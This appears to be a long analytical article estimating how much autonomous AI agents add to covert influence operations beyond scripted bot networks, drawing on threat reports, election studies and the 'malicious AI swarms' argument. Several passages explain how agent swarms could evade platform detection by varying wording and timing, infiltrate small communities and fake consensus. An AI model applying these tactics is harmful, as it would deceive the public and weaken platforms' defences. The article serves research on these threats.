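# How much autonomous AI agents add to influence operations beyond conventional bot networks

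## What is being compared, and what counts as an addition

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties, exiled opposition groups and marketing firms hired by clients all run them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the company that makes the Claude language models, gives the example of someone who opens a hundred social media accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country and uses them all to push one political view for a week. Readers cannot tell who is behind the accounts. A party that publishes the same messages under its own name is campaigning, not running an influence operation. The messages may be true in either case.

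Language models can now write an influence operation's messages, and agents built on those models can also post, reply and do part of the planning. How much this adds depends on the comparison. An operation with AI may look formidable compared with no operation, but much less so compared with a competent operation that has the same budget and no AI. An agent may add even less if the operator already had a chatbot to write with. A large increase in what an operator puts out can also leave the audience's beliefs unchanged.

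### How a conventional bot network works

A conventional bot network is a set of fake accounts run by scripts and human operators, who post fixed or hand-written text without a language model. Most platforms make new users confirm a one-time code sent by text message, so an operator who wants a thousand accounts needs a thousand working phone numbers. These are sold openly by people who run SIM farms, banks of SIM cards that receive the codes. The University of Cambridge publishes their prices daily in the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study behind it. The index puts a typical verification at around 50 cents, with wide variation. The big social networks cost less. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*, a Swiss news report, gives averages of eight US cents for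 Facebook and ten for X and Instagram, so verifying a thousand X accounts costs about $100.

Some operators control their accounts through racks of smartphones wired to a single computer, while others use software that imitates a person's activity on the platform, as Help Net Security's *The architecture of lies* describes. Either way, the accounts follow fixed instructions. USC Information Sciences Institute's *USC study finds AI agents can autonomously coordinate propaganda campaigns* lists typical instructions, such as always retweeting a particular account or replying with a particular hashtag. Much of the work is amplification, in which one account posts and hundreds of others like, share or comment to make the post look popular to readers and to the platform's ranking system.

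Ready-made amplification is cheap. The index quotes figures from 2022 and 2023 by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, showing that €10 bought 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment therefore cost fifty times as much as a like. There may be several reasons for this, but one is surely that comments need words, which scripts are worst at supplying.

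People supply them instead. The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation close to the state, whose staff posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 presidential election. Its accounts broadcast messages and also engaged with accounts the agency did not control. *Engaging with others*, an analysis of the agency's English-language Twitter activity from 2015 to 2017, found that this engagement went through three phases and was key to introducing new fake accounts.

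Platforms remove some of this activity through takedowns, in which they delete networks of accounts they judge to be deceptive and coordinated. Removal is inconsistent, though. When NATO StratCom COE bought fake engagement to test the platforms, most struggled to remove the accounts behind it, and X did comparatively well by removing half of those identified.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a simulator of influence campaigns, describes a trade-off in conventional operations between bots and human operators. Bots are cheap, but they repeat themselves, break easily and cannot hold a conversation. Human operators are more plausible, but they are slow and expensive, and a small staff cannot easily pass for many different ordinary people over a long period. Most claims made for AI in this field are that it removes this trade-off.

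### Conventional, AI-assisted, agent-run

An AI-assisted operation is one level up from the conventional network. People still direct each step but give a language model particular jobs, such as writing or translating. According to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), a study of social media wargaming, many campaigns now work this way, with the model producing material in quantity and human operators choosing what to use, editing it and deploying it. Anthropic describes several cases in which Claude took the place of a sub-editor in a news pipeline that people were already running.

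In an agent-run operation, the model also makes many of the choices. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) defines AI agents as autonomous entities that can reason and interact with minimal human supervision. Such an agent is a language model running in a loop. Software gives the model the current situation, the model proposes an action, and the software carries it out and includes the result in the next prompt.

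To see what this adds to a script, suppose a fake account complains about a new tax and a real user replies with an objection.

A script either doesn't respond to the reply or posts its usual hashtag. In an AI-assisted operation, a staff member has to notice the reply, paste it into a chatbot, choose among the drafts and post one, and can do this only for as many accounts as one person can watch. In an agent-run operation, the software immediately passes the reply to the model along with the agent's memory, which is a set of stored notes on who the account pretends to be and what it has said before. The model may use tools, such as a search engine to look up the tax rate. It may also do some modest planning, such as leaving the objection unanswered because the campaign's current aim is to gain followers rather than win arguments. If it does answer and the answer draws sympathy, the system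 records this, and the next day other accounts in the network make the same argument in other words.

TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*, a newsletter piece on the *IO Factory* simulations, describes an arrangement of this kind. A manager agent could revise its guidance as activity on the simulated platform changed, and operator agents chose actions throughout the run without a person directing each one. People set up the simulation and gave it its objectives, so autonomy in this sense covers running a campaign but not choosing its purpose, which the client still decides.

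Some operations are hard to classify as AI-assisted or agentic, and the most useful test is who picks the next step. Anthropic found operators whose custom software called Claude in fixed batches. Nobody sat typing prompts, but people had set the sequence of steps in advance, so the operation was AI-assisted. Anthropic also found operators moving their standing instructions from individual prompts into persistent memory files, which gives a model one component of an agent without the rest. *What is a Social Media Bot?* (2025), a comparison of bots and humans across more than 200 million Twitter users, follows an older usage that treats ordinary bots as AI agents too. Scripted accounts do act without a person at the keyboard, but they don't decide what to do next.

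More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic makes this point about computer intrusions, not propaganda. Several of the most serious intrusions in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Autonomy made operations faster, larger and cheaper, but their severity depended on many other factors.

### Uplift as a product of four ratios

Uplift is the difference a tool makes to what an operator achieves, compared with the same operator and the same budget without it. Anthropic uses the word in nearly this sense, for how much more harm an actor does with AI than without, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. The budget has to be part of the definition. An operation with AI and forty staff will probably outdo one without AI and four staff, and the difference tells us nothing about the AI. Holding the budget fixed also puts savings into the same currency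 as everything else: if a model does the work of three writers, the operator can spend those wages on more accounts or more posts, and the comparison counts what they buy. (An operator may of course prefer to keep the money. The uplift in effect is then nil, although the tool was well worth having.)

A simple formula helps to keep the parts of the comparison separate:

effect = posts × share of posts that survive removal × real viewers per post × change in belief per viewing

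Real viewers are people outside the operation's own accounts, and the operation's reach is the number of them who see its material. The formula counts viewings rather than people, so a person who sees ten posts counts ten times. If the third term is an average over the surviving posts and the fourth is an average over the viewings, the formula holds by arithmetic and does not depend on any theory of persuasion. It does simplify how removal works, since a post that a platform removes after a week has already had a week of viewers. The second term is therefore best read as the share of posts that stay up long enough for people to see them.

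People discussing AI-written propaganda easily forget the third term and tend to treat the number of posts as if it were the result. Olejnik and colleagues guard against this in their simulator, where a post cannot change anyone's belief until it is visible to a simulated civilian and the system has recorded an exposure.

Take the formula once for an operation with the tool and once for the same operation without it, and divide. Uplift is then the product of four ratios:

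uplift = (ratio of posts) × (ratio of survival) × (ratio of viewers per post) × (ratio of belief change per viewing)

A value of 1 means the tool made no difference, and a value below 1 means the operator would have done better without it.

The claimed effects of AI act on different terms. The scale effect, more output per worker or dollar, increases the number of posts. The quality effect, more persuasive or believable messages, mainly increases the change in belief per viewing. It can also affect other terms, because people share what they find convincing and moderators are less likely to notice text that reads as if a person wrote it. The adaptivity effect comes from changing messages, targets or behaviour in response to events, and can act on any of the last three terms. Accounts may change their posting pattern when the platform starts removing neighbouring accounts, move into conversations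 where people are replying, or answer a reader's specific objection. Arguments about agents, as opposed to AI in general, mostly concern adaptivity, because an AI-assisted operation already has most of an agent's writing ability.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A conventional network publishes 10,000 posts. Of these, 80% survive, each surviving post has 20 real viewers, and each viewing moves the viewer by 0.001 points on a 100-point scale of opinion. The total effect is 10,000 × 0.8 × 20 × 0.001, or 160 points spread over the whole audience. With agents, the operator publishes 30,000 posts on the same budget. The survival rate and the effect per viewing are unchanged, but the extra posts go to much the same audience, so each surviving post has only 10 viewers. The total effect is 30,000 × 0.8 × 10 × 0.001, or 240 points, so three times as many posts produce an uplift of 1.5. If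 the larger volume also alerted the platform, so that only 40% of posts survived, the effect would fall to 120 points and the uplift to 0.75, which means the agents would achieve less than the conventional network on the same budget.

The same arithmetic can separate the effect of agents from that of AI as a writing tool. Suppose that, on the same budget, the operator had kept people in charge, used a model only to write, and published 25,000 posts with 10 viewers each. That would be an uplift of 1.25 over the conventional network, so the agents' own contribution is 1.5 divided by 1.25, or 1.2. Half of the agents' apparent gain over the conventional network therefore comes from the language model, which the operator could have used without them.

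As the example suggests, the four ratios are not independent. More posts give a platform more traces to connect. Posts also compete for the same readers, so viewers per post will tend to fall as the number of posts rises. Targeting the people who are easiest to reach with a political message can increase reach but reduce persuasion, because those people often agree with the message already. A tenth viewing also may not have the same effect as the first.

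For this reason, a tripling of output in a threat report and a doubling of persuasion in a laboratory experiment can't be multiplied to give a sixfold uplift. The experiment's participants read the message because someone asked them to, while the posts in the threat report may have had no readers. A sound estimate would measure all four terms in the same operation, with and without the tool, which seems hard for anyone to do outside a simulation. Anthropic, for instance, can see an operation being built but says it loses sight of the material once it is published.

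Even simulations may measure something other than uplift. Olejnik and colleagues' main result in *IO Factory* is "directional lift", which is how much further a simulated population moves towards the campaign's target than in a matched run with no operators. This is a careful comparison of a campaign with no campaign. Measuring uplift, as defined above, would require a matched run with scripted bots of equal cost in place of the agents.

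### What operations achieved before language models

Measuring what agents add as a ratio also requires a baseline for the effect of conventional operations, and the evidence does not suggest a large one. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) looked for effects on voters from the most notorious operation before language models. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans in three waves between April 2016 and the eve of that year's presidential election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. The respondents had agreed to share their Twitter account names, so the researchers could collect everything posted over eight months by the accounts each person followed, some 1.2 billion posts, and pick out those from accounts Twitter had identified as part of foreign state campaigns.

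The reach was large in absolute terms. About 63% of users had at least one Russian post in their timelines, which scales up to roughly 32 million Americans. In the last month before the vote, the average respondent's timeline held about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from US politicians. Russian posts made up under 3% of the posts from these three sources.

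The average is also misleading, because the median respondent had no exposures in each week of that last month. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and ten per cent for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. The posts, which US investigators believe were meant to help Donald Trump, therefore went largely to people who already favoured him.

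Eady and colleagues measured how much each person had changed since an earlier date, and tested whether people with more exposure had changed more. The estimated relationships were around 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations for eight policy issues, ideology, and how far apart people thought the candidates stood. Failing to find a relationship is weak evidence that none exists, so they also tested how large a relationship the data could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations. They estimated that people's actual exposure, compared with none, was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78).

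That interval is stronger evidence against a large effect than against one that decided the election. Its upper end is about the size of Trump's 0.77-point winning margin in Wisconsin, although Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate, would have needed other states as well. Eady and colleagues stress most of the study's other limits. Exposure was not random, so the figures are associations. The researchers knew which posts were in a person's timeline but not which ones the person read. They studied only text on Twitter, which leaves out images, other platforms and the hacking of Democratic politicians' emails. They also suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect indirectly, by convincing Americans that it had succeeded and so weakening their trust in elections.

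Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary users, which supplied 75–80% of it by election day. Just 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the content that reached respondents' timelines. These figures suggest that how many people see a post depends on a few accounts that real people choose to retweet, so adding more average accounts would have increased exposure very little.

The Internet Research Agency relied heavily on human staff. Polychronis and Kogan (2025), in *Do Bots Do It Better?*, compared automated and human-run accounts in state-sponsored operations, which they attribute to more than 80 state actors over a decade. They grouped accounts into roles by the sequence of actions each took over its lifetime, then used linear models to relate success to automation, role and position in the network. Automated accounts did worse than human-run accounts on every measure of success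 and played a smaller, supporting part in a mostly human workforce. However, the extent to which an account produced material or amplified other people's was by far the strongest predictor of its success.

Some of the bots' poor showing may therefore reflect the tasks they were given. The result is also per account, while an operator on a budget cares about results per dollar. A bot that achieves a tenth of what a human-run account does, at a hundredth of the cost, is the better purchase. Still, the gap between bots and human-run accounts is large enough that an operator would gain a good deal if a language model let an automated account perform like a human-run one at close to a bot's price.

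Eady and colleagues studied accounts run by Russian employees posing as Americans and found no sign that the accounts had influenced anyone. An agent that performed as well as those employees might also have no detectable effect, and even three times the effect might still be too small to detect. A convincing case that agents are a political danger therefore has to show more than that they match human trolls at lower cost. It has to show that they operate at a far greater volume, reach audiences those trolls did not, or hold conversations that persuade people whom passing tweets did not.

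### Nimmo's Breakout Scale

Surveys linked to timelines are rare, and investigators who have just found an operation cannot wait for one. They usually rate it instead by how far it has travelled. The standard instrument is the work of Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, and appeared in 2020 as Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It relies on evidence that others can observe and check from the moment the posts appear, and its purpose is to let researchers compare operations as they find them. The six categories are:

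1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It stays in one community but appears on several platforms, or it spreads through several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several social media platforms.
4. It leaves social media altogether, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

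A "community" here is a set of people with something in common, such as supporters of one party. The large step is from Category Three to Category Four, where people with their own audiences begin to spread the operation's messages. Nimmo wrote partly to warn journalists, policymakers and celebrities that operators may target them for this reason. Anthropic rates each influence operation in its threat report on this scale.

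In the formula's terms, the scale is a rough guide to reach. It does not count viewers, and an operation that spreads widely on one enormous platform may have more of them than one spread thinly over five. The numbers are ranks, so Category Four is not twice Category Two. Nimmo also deliberately left out change in belief. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains that the scale offers a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. An operation can therefore rank high on the scale and have little effect on those people. The Russian campaign of 2016 led to congressional hearings, which on a generous reading is enough for Category Six, but Eady and colleagues found almost no relationship with votes.

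An operation with no readers could meet the literal definition of Category Six by calling for violence, because that criterion depends only on what the operation posts.

The more serious gap for agents is at the bottom of the scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but fits poorly when they don't aim for wide exposure, such as when fake personas build relationships or settle into a community. The paper proposes a framework that also covers conversations between one person and an AI, partly to assess the uplift from AI. Unlike a script, an agent can carry on a patient conversation. A network of agents that spent a year befriending a few hundred party members in one online forum would be in Category One, however much it changed their opinions.

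## The view that AI lowers costs but leaves reach unchanged

Many researchers accept that language models make propaganda cheaper but doubt that this makes it more effective. They argue that false and slanted text was never scarce, and that operators are held back by a lack of attention and of access to channels people trust. On this view, an operation that uses language models will publish more but achieve about the same.

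In terms of the uplift formula, posts go up, viewers per post go down in proportion, and uplift stays close to 1.

### The argument from scarce attention

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), a commentary written within a year of ChatGPT's release, is the fullest version of this argument. It addresses misinformation, which only partly overlaps with influence operations, since an operation may spread true messages and much misinformation comes from people who believe it. It examines three fears: that AI would increase the amount of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each reader.

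Simon and colleagues argue that a larger supply of misinformation spreads further only if misinformation is scarce or people want more than they can find. Neither seems to be true, since misinformation is plentiful and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users differ from others in traits such as low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to misinformation. Simon and colleagues also note that conspiracy theories are easy to find in every country but are more popular where there is more corruption.

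On quality, they point out that forgers have long had Photoshop, and that most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. Journalists can use the new tools too. They cite an estimate that, because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation. This is reassuring about the public's information as a whole, but less so about a single operation, which may need to sway only a few voters in a close election.

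Their reply on tailoring matters most for reach. A model can write a different message for each type of reader, but it does not improve the systems that deliver those messages. They wrote that the cost of reaching people, "rather than the cost of creating [content], remains a bottleneck".

The finite supply of attention supports this argument less than it appears to. All operations together cannot gain much attention, but one operation can still gain at the expense of everything else people read. The Russian campaign of 2016 filled so little of Americans' timelines that it could have doubled its share without coming near any limit. If something does hold such an operation back, it must be that people do not want its material or do not trust its source. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about demand.

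Operators can also spend the money they save on writing on distribution. Suppose an operator spends a share *s* of its budget on writing and the rest on distribution, and that reach is proportional to distribution spending. If AI makes the writing free, reach grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). That factor is 1.11 if writing takes up 10% of the budget and 2 if it takes up half. The sceptical view is therefore stronger for an operation that mostly buys likes and views than for one with a large staff of writers.

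### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not greatly increase effective misinformation, because distribution was the bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) checked this forecast in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, by reviewing every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one of these, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out typed messages.

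For the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. Often no special skill was necessary. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a recording of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

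The most famous case of that year was a robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. If an impersonator would have charged a few hundred dollars, AI cut the production cost several hundredfold, but the saving was tiny compared with the $6 million fine faced by the consultant who ordered the call. The people who answered also still had to believe that the president was calling them.

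Kapoor and Narayanan explain the pattern much as Simon and colleagues do. They argue that misinformation works mainly on people who already agree with it, who will accept even crude fakes, and that extra material competes for the same attention. They therefore did not expect better technology to make misinformation more effective.

Later data support Kapoor and Narayanan on how common deception is. *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of the political deepfakes in circulation, even at election time. The essay's other limits are more serious. WIRED's database could contain only known cases, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it may have missed many. They also say their account of demand may fit best where a race is close and polarised and the main parties can reach voters about equally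 well.

The main weakness of the cost comparison, when applied to agents, is that it covers a single deepfake and not work that needs new text for every reader. A few hundred dollars is cheap for a video that a million people might watch, but nobody would pay that for each of 10,000 replies to 10,000 strangers.

Both pieces are now old, but their authors did not change their position in what they wrote next. Simon and Altay, two of the three who wrote the 2023 commentary, again called the concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence" in *Generative AI and elections*. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay revisited their earlier prediction and stood by it, but it came out before the first reports of campaigns run by agents.

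*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes both groups' explanation. It argues that influencers and political consultants use AI openly or to flatter their own side because deceiving people carries legal and reputational risks. It identifies social context, rather than the cost of distribution, as a key limit on reach. If this is right, cheaper distribution would not help operators much either. But a foreign operator using a false name has little to fear from a lawsuit or a loss of reputation, so the restraint of domestic consultants is poor evidence about covert campaigns.

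### New tools in old playbooks

Evidence from inside real operations comes mostly from AI developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) drew on more than 40 networks the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. It found operators "building AI into their existing workflows, rather than building new workflows around AI". OpenAI intends this finding to cover influence operations, although the two examples given with it are a hacking group and a scam network. The company's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly found that operators typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts.

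OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes a typical case. Operators probably based in China used ChatGPT to write comments and make images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and is now OpenAI's principal investigator, told the news site CyberScoop that it looked like a "classic example" of a foreign operation joining a genuine domestic debate. The operation showed little sign of attracting attention outside its own network.

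OpenAI is not a disinterested witness, since it sells the tool in question. It also sees only the operators who use its models.

Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts on its platforms, while state-backed campaigns have typically had low reach. This is perhaps the best evidence for the sceptical view, because if a shortage of text had been holding operators back, such wide adoption should have increased their reach. But Meta can count only the networks it catches, and its defences may have improved over the same period, so the evidence is not conclusive.

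A study of the Russian campaign Storm-1516 suggests that reach comes from using social media influencers to pass stories to communities inclined to believe them. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who co-wrote the study, describe it in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The campaign invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's President Zelenskyy and his wife. Because almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, the researchers could follow each story by counting posts on X that contained both words. In the week after its release, a story made up about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on average.

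The researchers tracked only 11 stories over a year and a half, which one writer could produce in a few days. The influencers' audiences were the valuable part, as the sceptics would expect. But the study makes it harder to conclude that such operations achieve little. Linvill thinks the campaign aims to change what people talk about rather than what they believe, and by that standard 8% is a success. The figure presumably includes people debunking the story, since they would also have to mention Cartier.

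### DiResta's intermediate position

Renée DiResta, a researcher of online propaganda, takes a position between the sceptics and those who expect AI to transform influence operations. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), she accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Her examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, which goes well beyond writing posts.

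DiResta concedes more than Simon and colleagues, who doubted that better-made misinformation would matter. The sceptics predict an uplift close to 1, whereas she says only that the effect is unproven, which leaves open whether it is small or large. Evidence that agents had won large real audiences would weaken the sceptical view, but it would not show whether the agents had changed opinions, which is DiResta's question. That question may stay open for a long time, since even Eady and colleagues could not rule out small effects.

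### Whether agents can do the distribution as well

The four steps depend on writing and distribution being separate jobs, with AI doing only the writing. This was a fair description in 2023. In a footnote, Simon and colleagues considered chatbots that pose as real people, form relationships with users at scale and then feed them misinformation. They set the idea aside as "entirely speculative".

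Autonomous influence operations are less speculative now. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that hundreds of agents had opened networks of fake accounts and handled every stage of several campaigns. The campaigns were crude, and forming relationships is harder than opening accounts. Still, the campaigns used new workflows built around AI, of the kind OpenAI had not been finding a year earlier. OpenAI would have had difficulty detecting these campaigns because the operators used Chinese models that anyone can download.

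The reply to the sceptics is that social media accounts often reach people by writing to them. When an account answers a stranger, it appears in front of the stranger and perhaps the stranger's followers, and it can build a following through months of such exchanges. The Internet Research Agency paid staff to do this because scripts could not. Much of the cost of this kind of distribution came from writing to people one at a time. Cheaper text therefore lets operators reach more people, and the third step of the sceptics' argument fails. Agents can also work on reach directly. In the simulated campaign that TechLetters describes, they set up their presence on the platform, amplified material, tracked who saw it and used the results in later decisions.

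A sceptic can answer that an agent may do the work of distribution without reaching more people. An agent can send a million replies, but the people who receive them have no more time than before and may learn to ignore strangers. Looking trustworthy does not guarantee an audience either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes an operation that created a research institute, with supposed expert affiliates, whose posts mostly had few views.

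Two operations that did break out, one Russian and one Iranian, can support either side. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated them 5 and 4 on its six-point impact scale, where few earlier campaigns had risen above 2. The Russian operators ran a fake think tank through an invented director, and the Iranian operators placed articles in real news outlets under the names of invented journalists. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of the think tank's published work was original research by local employees who did not know who they were working for. The reach therefore depended heavily on people and institutions that readers already trusted, which fits the sceptical view. But inventing a journalist and pitching articles to editors is distribution work,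 and a language model can do much of it.

Chatbots may also be joining the channels that people trust. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Texas Senate candidate in the autumn of 2026. If chatbots tend to repeat whatever appears often enough online, an operator could get them to repeat its claims by publishing large amounts of inexpensive text. One episode cannot establish this, but the argument from scarce attention does not account for the possibility.

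### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against the sceptics would be agent-run accounts that start with no followers and no bought or borrowed channel, then win a real audience through their own posts and replies at a lower cost than human staff or paid influencers. This would have to happen repeatedly, since a few operations among many will succeed by luck. A weaker sign would be a rise in the typical reach of disclosed operations as agents spread, provided that platforms were still catching about the same share of operations.

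Large numbers of posts or accounts would not count against the sceptics' view, because the sceptics predict those too. A high rating on the Breakout Scale would not count either if the operation's human employees did the work behind it. Long conversations that changed a few people's minds are a harder case, because the sceptics would be right that reach had not grown but wrong that results would stay the same.

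## The view that coordinated agents are a new kind of operation

Researchers who hold the opposing view worry more about how many people seem to agree with a message than about how many read it. They argue that a network of agents can pass for a large group of people, and that such a group can influence people whom no single message would persuade.

The main statement of this view is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in the journal *Science*. Its 22 authors include the sociologist Nicholas Christakis and Maria Ressa, who runs the Philippine news site Rappler. The article defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. Under this definition, the agents also adapt in real time to how people and platforms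 respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

An operation can publish a large volume of AI-written posts without being a swarm. A follow-up on African politics, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of levels, from AI-assisted operations to agents that change their own messages and targets in response to engagement. At the highest level, which is still speculative, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

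### The five advances

In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues list five advances that matter for influence operations, starting with coordination. A script can make a thousand accounts act together only if someone has written the instructions beforehand. In a swarm of AI agents, each agent adapts to its own conversation and periodically synchronises with a central node. If a court ruling made a campaign's main argument obsolete, the operator of a scripted network would have to rewrite the posts, while a swarm could move all its accounts to a new argument within minutes, each in its own words. Agents might also divide up the work and form norms, which could drift away from the operator's instructions.

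Agents can also map who is connected to whom, pick out a receptive community and win followers there with appeals that suit its beliefs. A script can follow a list of accounts, but it can't join a fan forum's argument about last night's game. Filippo Menczer, who also co-wrote the article, writes in an essay republished by Stuff (2026) that such infiltration was by far the most effective tactic in a simulation by Menczer's team.

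Mimicking independent users helps agents avoid detection. Platforms look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, such as scripted accounts that share wording and timing. Agents can push the same point while varying their slang, profile pictures and posting rhythm, though detection studies are needed to establish whether such accounts last longer.

A swarm may also improve itself. A script posts the same thing whether or not anyone responds, while agents could try two versions of a message on similar audiences, keep the better one and repeat. Schroeder and colleagues imagine millions of these small tests. That seems optimistic for the operator, because each test needs many viewers. Suppose one version draws replies from 1% of viewers and another from 1.2%. By the usual rule of thumb, telling them apart reliably takes about 43,000 viewings of each, so a million such tests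 would take some 87 billion viewings. An operation with that audience would already have overcome what sceptics see as the main obstacle, which is reaching enough people. Replies are also only a stand-in for changed opinions, which the operator cannot see.

The last advance is constant presence. Scripted accounts can already run around the clock, but they can't draw on what a forum member told them months earlier. An agent with a memory can stay in a community for years as a familiar member, and Schroeder and colleagues think this could gradually change the community's language, symbols and identity.

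A well-staffed troll farm could do most of these things too, but slowly and at great expense. The *Science* article itself says that human-intensive operations could not match swarms "in speed or cost". Swarms are therefore a new kind of operation compared with scripted bots, but they differ only in degree from what the Internet Research Agency's employees did.

### How a false crowd might persuade

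The first harm Schroeder and colleagues describe is synthetic consensus. A swarm posts the same claim in several unrelated communities, adapting its style to each, and likes its own posts. A reader sees the claim from people who seem to have nothing in common, perhaps including political opponents, and concludes that most people believe it. City St George's, one author's university in London, describes this as the illusion that "everyone is saying this", which can work even when people dispute the individual claims.

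This could happen without anyone being especially gullible. Suppose posts in a neighbourhood forum report that a new clinic is turning patients away. A resident initially gives the story a 20% chance of being true, and treats each report as weak evidence, 1.2 times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 23%. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by about 6.2, which raises it to 61%. But if one operator wrote all ten, together they are worth no more than one report, and the probability should be no higher than 23%. Ten identical posts from scripted bots would have looked like a single source.

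Schroeder and colleagues make the same point through the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the combined judgement of many people can beat that of experts. That finding depends on people judging independently, which a swarm's agents only appear to do. People may also go along with an apparent majority, or keep quiet, to avoid standing out, even if they privately disagree.

The article's evidence for these effects on political opinion is indirect. Its central psychological claim, that citizens update their opinions according to peer norms more than evidence, has no citation. The preprint, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), made a stronger claim, with "not evidence" where the article has "more than evidence". It also acknowledged that field experiments on online manipulation find modest shifts in attitudes, if any.

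Both versions cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues. Online groups settled on a name for a pictured face, and a committed minority of about a quarter could then switch everyone else to another name. But participants earned money by matching their partners and had no attachment to any of the names, whereas people have held their views on immigration for years and have friends who share them. The preprint also cites experiments in isolated villages by Edoardo Airoldi and Christakis as evidence that influence can spread beyond a person's direct contacts. But those villagers were learning from people they knew, and a fake account would first have to build such relationships.

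If the mechanism works, it should work best in small communities. Suppose a forum has 200 active members, 20 of whom hold some view. Forty agents that each post four times as often as the average member would add as many posts as 160 members, and half of all posts would then support the view. In a national debate with a million active participants, 10% of whom hold the view, the operator would need 200,000 such agents to reach the same share. An operator could instead enter many small forums. Each would need its own sustained conversation, which agents make affordable.

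On this view, the change in belief per viewing in the uplift formula depends on both the message and how many different people the reader thinks have said the same thing. An operation could therefore increase its effect without reaching anyone new.

### The forecasts of 2023

The idea of using machines to fake a crowd is older than today's agents. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), including DiResta, drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts and observed that faking public opinion takes many speakers. Between 2014 and 2016, operatives often used bots for this, but the bots repeated the same text and platforms could spot them, so some well-resourced states moved to more carefully developed personas run by hand. The researchers expected language models to let even a small group look much larger online than it was.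 The *Science* article adds agents that coordinate with one another and learn from the response.

Goldstein and colleagues made seven forecasts about the actors, behaviour and content of influence operations. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists of more kinds, which remains uncertain because OpenAI has mostly found operators adding AI to work they were already doing. They also expected hired firms that automate their writing to become more important, and the market seems to be moving that way. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, point to Doublespeed, a venture-backed start-up that advertises control of thousands of social media accounts, and to documents describing GoLaxy, an influence system built on data harvesting, profiling and AI personas. These advertisements and documents are better evidence of what the firms offer than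 of what they achieve.

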